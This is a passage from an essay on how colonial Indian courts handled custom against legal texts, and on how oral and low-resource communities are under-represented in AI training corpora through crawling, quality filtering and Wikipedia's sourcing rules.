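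Islamic legal theory did not usually treat custom as an independent source of law, so judges who put texts first could claim more support from tradition in Muslim cases than in Hindu ones. But customary law governed some family matters among Muslim groups such as the Mapillas of Malabar and the Khojas and Memons of western India. Those who took the texts as their standard attributed these customs to Hindu influence and considered them un-Islamic.

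Reliance on texts did not always harm the weaker party. The legal scholar Flavia Agnes found that opponents of Muslim women's claims could invoke custom to deny the women rights they held under Islamic law.

### Precedent replaces the pandits

In 1864 the colonial government dismissed the pandits and maulavis from its courts and abolished the judicial post of qadi, or Muslim judge. An 1880 act restored the qadis, but only with non-judicial duties. By then judges had enough reported decisions to rely on precedent.

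This change gave more power to English-trained judges and lawyers, and it probably ended one of the ways custom had reached the courts. The pandits' written opinions had mixed custom with rough readings of the treatises and stories from epics and legends. The mixture exasperated men like Jones, but some of it came from people who knew how their neighbours lived. A judge who followed precedent learned only of the customs that earlier courts had noticed.

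Precedent also preserved mistakes. Derrett warned students that much nineteenth-century case law on Hindu matters was only partly competent, or simply bad, and told them to ignore any case before 1930 that his textbook did not mention. Cohn finds it ironic that Hastings and Jones set out to give Indians their own ancient law and keep English law away, but their successors ended up with a form of English case law called Hindu law.

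### When custom won in court

Some officials saw the problem early. In Madras, F. W. Ellis insisted that judges needed to know customary law as well as the dharmashastra, and he wanted the *Mitakshara* made available in Tamil to reduce the influence of Brahmins. In western India, the Bombay Regulation of 1827 gave local usage precedence over written Hindu or Muslim law.

The most important ruling came from the Privy Council in London, the highest court of appeal for British India. *Collector of Madura v Moottoo Ramalinga* (1868) concerned the estate of Ramnad in the far south, where a widow had adopted a son after her husband's death. The government's collector disputed the adoption, which would give the estate an heir. The Privy Council had to decide whether she could adopt without her husband's express authority. It upheld the adoption and declared that in Hindu law "clear proof of usage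 will outweigh the written text of law".

The Madura ruling is strong evidence that colonial courts did not simply ignore custom, but its requirement of "clear proof" limited its reach. A party who relied on custom had to produce witnesses and past instances, while a party who relied on a recognised text could cite a page. The judges in the case also consulted treatises and the opinions of pandits, so their decision did not rest on custom alone.

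Nine years later J. H. Nelson, a British official in Madras, was still complaining. He accused the Madras High Court of relying on fifteen false principles, as Srikantan describes in *A Forgotten Chapter in the History of Hindu Law* (2022). One was that a custom could not prevail unless a court had already recognised it, however long people had followed it. Nelson pointed out that many Tamils divorced and that widows remarried, contrary to the Sanskrit rules. He asked for a commission to investigate the customs of each caste and draw up a code from them.

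Justice Lewis Innes of the High Court replied that his court had to follow doctrine laid down by the Privy Council. He also cited an inquiry in Bombay, which had found that the practices of various castes conformed to the principles of Hindu law. Since there were no treatises on family law in Tamil, he reasoned, the Sanskrit ones probably applied. But Tamil families could have had rules of marriage and inheritance without writing treatises about them.

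Nelson was not neutral either. Derrett noted that he passed over Sanskrit texts when they supported his own case. The commission he wanted never came about, and Madras kept its text-based law.

### Two other methods: Punjab and Natal

Officials in Punjab tried something close to what Nelson proposed. The British annexed the region in 1849, and an act of 1872 required its courts to decide matters such as inheritance and marriage by custom, and to use religious law only where no custom applied. Officers assessing the land tax called together the leading men of each tribe, asked them a list of questions and wrote the answers in a register known as the *riwaj-i-am*, or general custom.

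This method used neither scripture nor pandits, but the officer still chose the questions and the people who answered them. He asked landholding men, who commonly replied that male relatives inherited ancestral land ahead of daughters. A question such as "Does a daughter inherit?" also called for a general rule, even from villagers who might have decided each case on the daughter's circumstances.

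Courts treated an entry in the register as good evidence of custom, and anyone who disputed the entry had to disprove it. In *Salig Ram v Maya Devi* (1955), India's Supreme Court held that the presumption in favour of an entry was weak if the entry harmed women who had had no chance to speak to the officials, and that a few contrary instances could rebut it.

Recording custom did not always favour senior men. In response to a series of revolts in Chotanagpur, a tribal region of eastern India, the British wrote down custom and created councils to apply it. *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* notes that male elders had shaped these customs and rarely consulted women. It also reports the historian Asoka Sen's finding that the British redefinition of custom gave widows and daughters new opportunities.

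The colony of Natal, in southern Africa, went further than Punjab by turning custom into legislation. Its officials drew up a Code of Native Law in 1878, at first as a guide for magistrates, and in 1891 the colony made a revised version binding. The Code treated African women as permanent minors under male guardianship and gave household heads wide control over family property. It also named the colonial governor Supreme Chief over the African population. Both household heads and the government could describe the power they gained as traditional.

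A Punjabi litigant could call witnesses to show that the register of customs was wrong, but a litigant in Natal could not override a binding section of the Code of Native Law by proving that a family or chiefdom followed a different custom. Parts of the codes that succeeded it remained in force until 2008, when South Africa's Constitutional Court struck them down.

### What historians dispute

Historians agree that British rule changed Hindu law but disagree about how deeply. According to Davis, Derrett, Ludo Rocher and the historian David Washbrook, among others, see a sharp break with the past, while the anthropologist C. J. Fuller and the legal scholar Werner Menski find more continuity. Fuller showed that judges of India's Supreme Court have interpreted sacred texts directly in several leading cases, and argued that the judges reason much as pandits used to.

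Davis sides with those who see a break and uses Fuller's own evidence to argue against him. If courts before British rule seldom applied sacred texts directly, judges who do so now are following a colonial habit. Davis also finds little trace of *mimamsa*, the traditional method of interpreting Sanskrit texts, in modern judgments. A book written to show its use in modern Hindu law contains only one case that refers to it by name.

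Davis faults Fuller for having no reliable account of earlier legal practice to compare with modern judgments, but he weakens his own case by acknowledging that little evidence survives of how the many local systems worked. It is therefore uncertain how much legal practice changed under colonial rule, although the new courts, the translated digests and the dismissal of the pandits are well documented.

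Scholars also disagree about what replaced custom. Srikantan and *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* emphasise the spread of Brahmin norms to people who had not lived by them. Cohn emphasises English case law, and Davis thinks that courts used sacred texts mostly to embellish decisions they had reached by other means. These accounts are compatible if precedent preserved the earlier choices of text. A judge in 1890 who followed a decision from 1850 might be applying a pandit's reading of Manu without having read Manu himself. But the historian Mitra Sharafi warns against overstating the importance of the early obsession with scripture, because judges had considerable freedom in how they used the texts.

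Indians also used the courts for their own ends, and some litigants, including women, became skilled at it. A servant could in principle face a landlord there as an equal, though the cost of repeated appeals ruined poorer parties. Many disputes never reached a British judge. People increasingly took land disputes to the state's courts but kept settling caste and kinship matters in their caste councils.

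## How oral and low-resource communities appear in training corpora

Courts, clerks and ethnographers decided which customs were written down. The people who build training corpora then make a further selection from what is on the web. Many start with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, whose language statistics have become the standard evidence that models cover much of the world poorly. The statistics show a severe imbalance between languages, but they measure only how many pages are in each language, not what those pages describe.

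### Pages and people

One simple measure of the imbalance is a language's share of the corpus divided by its speakers' share of the world's population. A ratio of 1 means the language is represented proportionately. Dennison's Aeon essay puts English at 44% of Common Crawl and about 20% of people, which gives a ratio of 2.2. Hindi, with 0.2% of Common Crawl and 7.5% of people, has a ratio of about 0.03. Common Crawl therefore holds roughly eighty times as much English per English speaker as Hindi per Hindi speaker.

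Newer figures hardly change this. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English made up 40.58% of the pages in a July 2026 crawl. Its ratio is still about 2.2 because recent estimates of its speakers are also a little lower. For Hindi, *Chitrakshara* (2026), a paper on a dataset for Indian languages, repeats the figure of 0.2%. It puts Malayalam, the main language of Kerala, at 0.017% of one crawl.

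Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested models in 30 languages and listed each language's number of speakers beside its share of a March 2026 web crawl. The ratios below are calculated from their figures and a world population of 8.2 billion. The speaker numbers include second-language speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of people (%) | Share of pages (%) | Ratio |
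|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.0045 | 0.038 | 8.4 |
| German | 135 | 1.6 | 5.98 | 3.6 |
| English | 1,500 | 18.3 | 41.06 | 2.2 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 13.4 | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Icelandic scores about 800 times higher than Tagalog on this measure, although Tagalog has more than 200 times as many speakers. Burkert and colleagues point out that English dominates the Philippine internet. Pages that Filipinos write in English count toward the English total, so a low ratio for Tagalog does not mean that Filipinos write little.

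The page counts are also rough. Common Crawl labels each page by its main language using CLD2, a program that can detect 160 languages. A page in any of the several thousand others gets either a wrong label or none. Burkert and colleagues warn that the counts probably understate languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. When the GDELT Project, which monitors world news, ran CLD2 over two years of transcripts from the Russian television channel Russia 1, the program detected 139 languages, many of them presumably in error.

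OBDILCI, a group that studies languages on the internet, has published a rival estimate. In July 2025 it calculated that about 20% of web content was in English and 3.8% in Hindi, with a margin of error of 20% either way. Its version of the ratio is 1.42 for English and 0.66 for Hindi, a gap of about twofold rather than eightyfold.

OBDILCI estimates the content of the whole web from indirect indicators, while Common Crawl counts the pages it has collected. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content" and has started projects to widen its coverage. If OBDILCI is even roughly right, Hindi speakers have written far more than the archive holds, and better crawling could recover some of it. The archive's figures are still the better guide to what models have learned from, though developers add other sources and adjust the proportions.

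Much of the imbalance remains in the datasets that developers share. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined those on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. English made up 57% of the text. The datasets' labels listed 7,934 languages, but 96% of these appeared only in multilingual datasets, and typically in only a few. A developer can therefore list thousands of languages while having very little text in most of them.

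A language's share of the corpus affects how well models handle it. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into another language and back, then compared the result with the original. Translation quality correlated strongly with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl (0.86, where 1 would be perfect). Models did much worse on languages with a small share, but the gap shrank with successive model releases.

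### Languages at the edge of the written record

It is hard to say how many languages have no established written use. When Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) built the speech recognition system described in *Omnilingual ASR* at Meta, they accepted only languages with a form of writing that people use often and that the community can read. ScriptSource, a reference database on writing systems, lacked enough information about the scripts of 2,586 languages, about a third of the world's total. Keren and colleagues caution that these languages are not necessarily unwritten. Some may have several competing ways of writing, or one that no outsider has documented.

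A community may also have a script that computers handle badly. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) counts 158 scripts in current use and finds that 60 of them lack full digital support, which includes keyboards and software that turns scanned pages into text. Vai and N'Ko, both from West Africa, have only partial support.

In 2020 Joshi and colleagues published a survey that sorted languages into classes from 0 to 5 by how much data existed for each, and researchers still use it to describe these differences. Dennison reports their finding that 88% of languages had been so neglected in AI that catching up would take enormous, perhaps impossible, effort. The classes also distinguish between languages that the term "low-resource" groups together. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) lists Assamese in class 1, Swahili in class 2, Bengali in class 3 and Hindi in class 4, yet Dennison calls both Hindi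 and Swahili low-resource.

Since 2020, corpus builders have added languages faster than they have found substantial text for them. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a training corpus that covers 2,282 languages, only 155 of which have high or medium resources. Text in African languages remains especially scarce. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that 53 of Wikipedia's 341 active languages were African, and together they had less than 5% of its articles. Their share of a large multilingual web corpus was below 0.5%.

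Models, meanwhile, have become more capable in languages with little text. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in English and four Nigerian languages. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their knowledge of Britain and the United States when questioned in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. A language's class in the 2020 survey therefore no longer reliably predicts whether the best models can answer questions in it.

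*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* scores 7,613 languages on vitality and "digitality". The vitality score is based on the number of first-language speakers and how securely parents pass the language to their children. The digitality score combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and a catalogue of language archives. Subtracting vitality from digitality shows whether a language has more or less of a digital presence than its strength offline would suggest.

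The study divides the languages into four groups at the median of each score. "Strongholds" (33% of languages) score high on both, and "Fading Voices" (36%) score low on both. "Digital Echoes" (6%) have a strong digital presence but low vitality. The study focuses most on the "Invisible Giants" (27%), which have high vitality but little digital presence.

The study describes the Invisible Giants as about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers, but its method does not support this. A language needs only above-median vitality to qualify, and most languages are small. If 2,000 languages had two million first-language speakers each, they would account for four billion people, about half of humanity. Elsewhere the study gives "millions" as the total for all these languages combined, which is far more plausible. The label "Stronghold" is also misleading, since about 2,500 languages qualify and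 most of them cannot have much text if *DCAD-2000* is right.

The regional pattern is more convincing. Vital languages with little digital presence cluster in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas, while even small European languages tend to have more than expected for their number of speakers. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* attributes this to colonial rule. Data from a single point in time cannot separate that cause from poverty or poor internet access, which may themselves have colonial roots.

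The measure also leaves out private messages, as the study acknowledges. Relatives who argue on WhatsApp about what a groom's family should bring are putting their norms into writing, often in the language they speak at home. Web crawlers cannot collect these messages, so they are no more available for training than speech.

### What the small-language text consists of

When a language has few web pages, a single institution can supply a large part of them. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured how much of FineWeb-2, a multilingual training corpus built from Common Crawl, came from state media. The share was 17.8% for Uyghur, 8.3% for Turkmen, 7.8% for Belarusian and 6.8% for Khmer, and most of this text came from state-controlled outlets. Russian and Chinese have many more state media pages, but they also have much more other text, so their shares are only 1.0% and 0.2%.

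These shares cover pages on every subject, so state media might supply a larger or smaller part of what a corpus contains about marriage or inheritance. But a government newspaper has more reason to present an approved custom as national heritage than to report that a village ignores the marriage code. A model trained on such pages could use a small language fluently and still describe its speakers' customs as the government would like to see them.

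Religious translation is the other large source of text in these languages. Missionaries were often the first outsiders to write a language down, and the Bible may be the longest text in that language. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* reports that commercial language technology still relies on translations and grammars that missionaries produced in colonial times.

The clearest figures come from speech datasets, where scripture read aloud provides both the audio and the matching text. Keren and colleagues describe CMU Wilderness, a collection of Bible recordings in nearly 700 languages. MMS, which is mostly religious, covers more than 4,000 languages, far more than any other speech collection they mention. *OpenBibleTTS* adds Bible recordings in 37 languages, with around 100 hours each for Hindi, Bengali, Assamese and Swahili. These figures show how many languages depend on scripture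 for recorded speech, but not scripture's share of written corpora, which also draw on Wikipedia, news and government sites.

A Bible translation is a misleading source on local custom because it is full of another society's norms. In Genesis, Jacob works seven years for the right to marry Rachel, and Deuteronomy tells a man to marry his dead brother's childless widow. A translator has to express these passages in local words for bride, payment and kin. If a corpus contains little else in the language, a model will learn those words mainly from accounts of ancient Israelite marriages. It might then describe a local payment as the price of a wife, when the families see it as the start of a long exchange. Nobody seems to have tested for this error, but it follows from how models learn the meanings of words.

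Machine translation creates a similar problem. An English article on "African marriage customs" can be turned into an Igbo or Yorùbá page in seconds, and CLD2 will label it the same way as a page written by a native speaker. The translated page raises the language's share of the corpus without adding anything its speakers know. Readers could also mistake the outsider's account for the community's own, and models could reproduce it as such.

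Even genuine writing may come from an unusual group of people. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* notes that clergy, scholars and heritage enthusiasts can produce a great deal of digital text in a language while its everyday speakers dwindle. These writers know a lot about custom, but they are also the most likely to write it down as a set of rules. Filters that remove informal text, discussed in the next section, strengthen this tendency.

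### Recorded speech

*Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) argues that many predominantly oral languages have substantial audio resources, and that they lack suitable technology rather than data. Most speech translation systems first turn speech into text, so they fail for languages without a commonly used writing system. The argument is sound, but even a radio archive with thousands of hours of a language rarely found on the web will not affect a text-trained model until somebody transcribes it.

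Speech is now transcribed on an enormous scale, but mostly from broadcasts. The GDELT Project has used software to transcribe more than 2.5 million hours of television news from around the world. It is unknown whether any developer trains on those transcripts, but they would add little about custom. Newsreaders speak from scripts, and village disputes reach the news only when they become violent or strange. Other well-known speech collections come from audiobooks and parliamentary debates, which are also closer to writing than to ordinary talk.

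The newer collections record ordinary people. The one by Keren and colleagues covers the most languages. They commissioned recordings to train a speech recognition system, aiming for ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages and an hour of speech from each person. The published dataset covers more than 300 languages, with an average of ten hours each. The system recognises more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier speech recognition system had covered.

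The speakers responded to prompts resembling survey questions, such as whether a few close friends are better than many casual acquaintances. The team supplied more than 1,500 prompts so that people could skip any they disliked, and many speakers strayed from the topic. One person who began by imagining life as a bird ended with a detailed account of how local birds nest. Another may well have explained a custom, such as how to greet a mother-in-law. Such answers are closer to living custom than a statute is, but each is still one person's recorded explanation, with no one there to disagree.

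A recording of a dispute hearing would have failed Meta's quality checks. Reviewers treated a second voice in the background as a critical error, along with singing, street noise and a crowing rooster. The project also asked speakers not to give anyone's full name, health information or political affiliation. In Molepolole anyone present may question the parties, and the case at Mafikeng depended on what a particular headman had done, so a recording that followed these rules could not capture either hearing. A recording of a wedding would be even less likely to pass because of the songs and crowds.

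These rules suit the project's purpose. Overlapping voices make it harder to train a speech recogniser, and the ban on personal details protects people whose family quarrels might otherwise appear in a public dataset. Even recordings of one speaker were difficult to transcribe. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their own language, so typists did the work, or someone wrote notes by hand for others to digitise later. Incomplete or summarised transcripts, which resemble the Tiv court scribes' one-line register entries for marriages, made up 22% of the critical transcript errors.

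Other projects have collected far more speech in fewer languages. African Next Voices, a consortium of universities and a Nigerian data science organisation, aims to provide tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to twenty of Africa's most widely spoken languages. Mozilla's Common Voice, which relies on volunteers, now covers more than 300 languages. Keren and colleagues describe the African recordings as culturally rich, but a recording can contain many proverbs and local details without including any argument about what someone ought to have done.

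In India, *VAANI* (2026) organises its recordings by district, which could help researchers find local variation that a national total for each language hides. In Shimoga, a district of Karnataka, it collected 206 hours of speech in four languages and transcribed 11 hours. It has 14,868 hours of Hindi, of which about 957 are transcribed, and fewer than eight hours of Lepcha, a language of the eastern Himalayas, with no transcripts. Most of the recordings therefore cannot be used by a model trained on text.

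Speech collections also reproduce some of the web's inequalities. *Task-Lens* (2026) examined 50 Indian speech datasets and found 16,154 hours of Indian English but 3,981 of Hindi. The range is even wider in Africa, where *Voice of a Continent* (2025) lists about 738 hours for Yorùbá and just over one hour for Standard Moroccan Tamazight, a Berber language.

Such projects mainly train software to transcribe speech, so their effect on chatbots is mostly indirect. A good recogniser for a small language could transcribe other recordings, including the oral archives that Keren and colleagues hope to make searchable. If someone has recorded a chief's court or an elder teaching initiates, the transcript could then be added to a training corpus if the community consents. The new collections have made this more feasible for hundreds of languages, but they mostly contain recordings of people talking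 alone.

### Language share and norm coverage

A community's customs and its language can enter a corpus separately, so none of these measurements shows how well the corpus covers the community's norms. Very little Tiv text is online, but Bohannan's 54 marriage cases are in English. A model trained on his book could give a detailed answer about Tiv bridewealth in the 1950s even if it had been trained on no Tiv text. Its answer would still rely on seventy-year-old information and carry the biases that Bohannan himself described.

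A language with plenty of written text can still have little about its speakers' everyday customs. Hindi has news sites, film gossip, government notices and school textbooks, and a better crawler would collect more of them. But another hundred million pages about cricket and politics would not show how families in one district of Bihar divide land when a brother has moved to Delhi, because the people who know have little reason to write it down in any language.

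*NaijaFacts* provides some evidence that language and local knowledge are separate gaps. Switching the question from English to Yorùbá lowered models' accuracy by 22 to 24 percentage points on questions about Britain and the United States, but by only 9 points on questions about Nigeria. Accuracy on Nigeria was already low in English, so there was less knowledge for the change of language to make harder to retrieve. More Yorùbá text would therefore help with the language gap, but it would help with the knowledge gap only if it contained information about Nigeria that English sources lack. These were questions of fact, however. Models may know etiquette better than they know Nigeria in general, since GPT-5 did very well in English on the settled Yorùbá norms that Gali and colleagues tested.

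Nigerian Pidgin is another reason not to rely on corpus share. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) puts its speakers at more than 100 million and attributes its poor technical support partly to the stigma attached to languages that arise from contact between peoples. Its Wikipedia has only about 1,600 articles, fewer than those in Hausa, Igbo or Yorùbá. Yet models in the *NaijaFacts* tests lost less accuracy in Pidgin than in the other three, because so much of its vocabulary comes from English. The models can understand the language without having read much of what its speakers say to one another in markets and family meetings, where they apply many of their norms.

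A measure of norm coverage would have to start from a community and a practice instead of a language. For uncle-niece marriage in Karnataka, researchers could search a corpus for every passage on the subject in any language. They could then record who wrote each passage and when, and whether it states a rule or describes what a particular family did. Twenty copies of the Hindu Marriage Act would count as one source. The search would be laborious, and it would miss passages that never name the custom, such as a complaint that an uncle had been passed over for a stranger. But unlike the share of pages in Kannada, it could distinguish a corpus that lacks the custom from one that contains it mainly as a prohibition.

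## How filtering and tuning favour formal, common statements

Before training a model, developers discard most of what a crawler collects, and programs called quality filters do much of the selecting. A filter might discard the page on which a woman in Mysore explains why she married her uncle. Even if the page passes the filter, later stages of training may leave the model more likely to repeat the general rule in the Hindu Marriage Act than her explanation.

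### How a quality filter works

A web crawl is full of privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and spam. Nobody can read billions of pages to remove them, so developers use an automated quality filter. The developer chooses reference texts that seem well written and trains a classifier (a program that sorts items into groups) to tell them apart from a random sample of web pages. The classifier then scores every page in the crawl by how closely it resembles the reference texts. The developer drops the pages below a cutoff, or keeps each page with a probability that rises with its score.

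In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, its 2020 model. They trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts from 240 million words of Common Crawl. The reference texts were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The classifier used only the words and word sequences in a document, and it classified about 92% of the test documents correctly.

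This procedure does not check whether a page is true. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sources. Subject and style clearly affected scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces by American high school students, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, on a scale of 100, than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

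The same pattern appeared in essays for an English exam. The essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experiences. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than novels and non-fiction.

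A filter like this would probably give low scores to writing that shows a norm in use. A personal account of a family quarrel over wedding gifts uses "I" and "we", reports what people said to one another, and is often short, whereas a legal textbook on marriage is long and impersonal. Gururangan and colleagues did not score pages about custom, so this is an inference from the features they measured.

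### Whose pages the early filters kept

Gururangan and colleagues also used the student articles to compare places. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and matched 968 of the schools to census and education records. Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average, but each effect was small. A doubling of local home values went with a one-point rise in the score, as did a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. Together, all the school and area traits explained 14% of the variation between newspapers.

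*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined a much wider range of writers. It took 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creators and ran one other page from each through ten filters, six that judged quality and four that checked whether the page was in English. A website's topic usually predicted its quality score better than its region did. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but a country's scores were not significantly linked to its gross domestic product. The study did not repeat the comparison of rich and poor or urban and rural areas, so the evidence for that finding still comes mainly from American school newspapers.

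The filters generally kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to favour organisations, which can afford editors. One widely used set of rules, which checks features such as length and repetition, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. Many of the low-scoring pages were lists of products. A filter that favours formal prose may therefore not favour official bodies.

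Several filters favoured legal websites. One scored pages by how predictable their wording was to a program trained on Wikipedia. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, they kept 24% of the pages from legal websites, a higher share than for any other topic. Three other filters were especially likely to drop a group of mostly personal blogs. But the rules on length and repetition removed fewer pages from blogs and legal websites than from almost any other group, so not every filter favours legal prose over personal writing. Most of these legal pages were presumably law firms' descriptions of their services, which are only a rough stand-in for statutes and judgments.

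CLD2, the program Common Crawl uses to label languages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as pages from northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed one test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed languages or gave translations, and others contained names of people and places that the language checks misclassified as another language. An English page about a Tamil wedding that gives the Tamil name and words for each rite might be removed for both reasons.

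### African American Language as a test case

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied how corpora represent African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They searched 12 English-language corpora with a classifier that estimates which group's language a text most resembles. In RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, it flagged 0.18% of documents (±0.09 points). In FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only pages with high scores for educational value, it flagged 0.0009%, a share 200 times smaller.

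The classifier made many mistakes. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to check texts it had flagged in C4, another corpus in the study. The speakers found features of African American Language in only 44.7% of the texts the classifier had rated 50% to 60% likely to be African American Language, and in even fewer, 23%, of those it had rated more than 90% likely. Many of the wrongly flagged pages were lists of search terms and names of rap artists.

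Nobody measured how many genuine examples the classifier missed, so the true shares could be lower or higher than the reported ones. The gap between the two corpora is better evidence than either figure alone if the classifier made similar errors in both.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen gave lower scores to pages flagged as African American Language than to pages flagged as the English typical of white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference text, so scoring pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia does not always lower a dialect's scores.

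In a second test, Deas and colleagues compared tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations, all in African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest. This is evidence against filters being the main reason models learn so little from speech. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more, because such transcripts are rare online.

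The surviving pages were often poor examples of the dialect. The native speakers judged that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found its features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those appeared to be machine-written, and some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. About 12% of the flagged C4 documents overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

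*Data Caricatures* shows that filters can reduce how much of one group's everyday speech a corpus contains, and that much of what remains can be imitation. But a dialect's share of a corpus, like a language's, does not measure how well the corpus covers the norms of its speakers, who may also describe them in standard English.

### What filters select for in 2026

Commercial developers publish little about their filters, so open research projects are the best guide to current methods. Several still use encyclopaedias and exams as their models of good text. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained filters with exam questions, text drawn from Wikipedia, and questions paired with model answers as positive examples, and random web pages as negative ones. They assumed that the random pages contained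 mainly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise", and so treated informality as a defect.

In one experiment by Turki and colleagues, a filter trained only on Nordic languages ranked French pages almost the same way as a French filter did, with a correlation of 0.88. They see this as evidence that quality has common features across languages, but they warn that the filters may have learned the formatting of Wikipedia articles or question-and-answer datasets. If so, a well-informed account of a custom could score badly because it is laid out like a letter.

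They also found that a filter can be too strict. When they kept the top 15% of French pages instead of the top 10%, a small model's score on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, rose from 42% to 47%. This was a single comparison, so part of the gain could be chance.

Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended two English filters to more than 100 languages. One was the educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu, and the other selected text resembling answers to instructions. They translated about five million web pages into English, scored the translations, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original pages. The classifier therefore rated a Basque page by estimating how an English filter would score its translation. To test it on less common languages, they checked whether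 it scored machine-written encyclopaedia entries higher than ordinary web pages.

Their results nevertheless count against the fear that such filters destroy cultural knowledge. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, their largest model scored 61.6% with the adapted educational filter and 61.4% with an existing multilingual one. It scored slightly lower, 59.3%, with a version of the filter trained only on English. On INCLUDE, small models trained from scratch scored 29.1% with pages selected by the educational filter and 28.2% without this filtering.

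The CulturalBench comparison is a weak test, though. The largest model had been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before Sabolčec and colleagues trained it on 63 billion tokens of filtered text, less than 1% of the total. Each question in both benchmarks also has only one accepted answer, so filtering could remove many accounts of how families argue about inheritance without affecting these scores.

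Developers have a practical reason to keep using such filters. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) trained French and English models on pages chosen for good writing instead of educational value. Another AI model generally preferred the text these models produced to that of comparable models, but they did worse on standard benchmarks. The researchers also found that filters tend to give very high scores to benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. A developer who chooses a filter by its benchmark results will therefore tend to choose one that favours exam-like pages.

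Even the filter that Godey and colleagues used favoured credible sources, well-defined terms and correct grammar. A villager's accurate account of how her family settled a quarrel may have none of these.

### Wikipedia's rule about sources

Wikipedia is both a source of training text and a reference for many filters, so its rules affect a corpus in two ways. English Wikipedia requires claims to be checkable in reliable, published sources, and it bars editors from adding what they know only from experience. An article on an inheritance custom can therefore cite a statute, a judgment or an anthropologist's book, but an elder who has settled disputes under that custom for forty years cannot cite those hearings.

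Wikipedia's rule requiring published sources lets strangers, who often write under pseudonyms, resolve disagreements without having to trust one another. Without it, anyone could invent a custom and attribute it to a relative. The rule still admits a good deal of living practice through newspapers and ethnographies, but it excludes customs that nobody has published anything about. It also carries any bias in the published record into Wikipedia.

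In 2011 the Indian researcher Achal Prabhala led an experiment in oral citation with support from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. Participants in India and South Africa recorded people describing everyday practices, put the recordings online and cited them in Wikipedia articles in Malayalam, Hindi and Sepedi. One subject was *dabba kali*, a children's game in Kerala that millions of people knew but few publications described. Some editors objected that interviewing a villager was original research, which Wikipedia bans. English Wikipedia did not change its general rule.

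Oral citation suits games better than disputed norms. Most players can explain a game's rules, and others can correct mistakes in the explanation by playing. A recording of one elder on whether daughters inherit would have the same weakness as the *riwaj-i-am*, the register of custom in Punjab that British officers compiled by questioning leading men. A recording of several people disagreeing would be better evidence, but an encyclopaedia editor would still have to summarise it.

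Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that women and rural people are under-represented among Wikipedia's editors, and that a fairly small number of people write most of the content. Someone in a city may therefore use books by other city dwellers to write the article about a village custom.

Some developers have used Wikipedia's choice of sources to filter the rest of the web. For its first LLaMA model, Meta trained a filter to recognise pages similar to those that Wikipedia articles cite. Lucy and colleagues rebuilt this filter and found that keeping the top-scoring tenth of all pages retained 28% of pages from news and media websites. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth instead dropped 21% of pages from the blog group. The filter took a preference that Wikipedia's editors had applied when choosing sources for particular claims in an encyclopaedia, and extended it to billions of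 pages they had not considered.

### How a model overproduces the common answer

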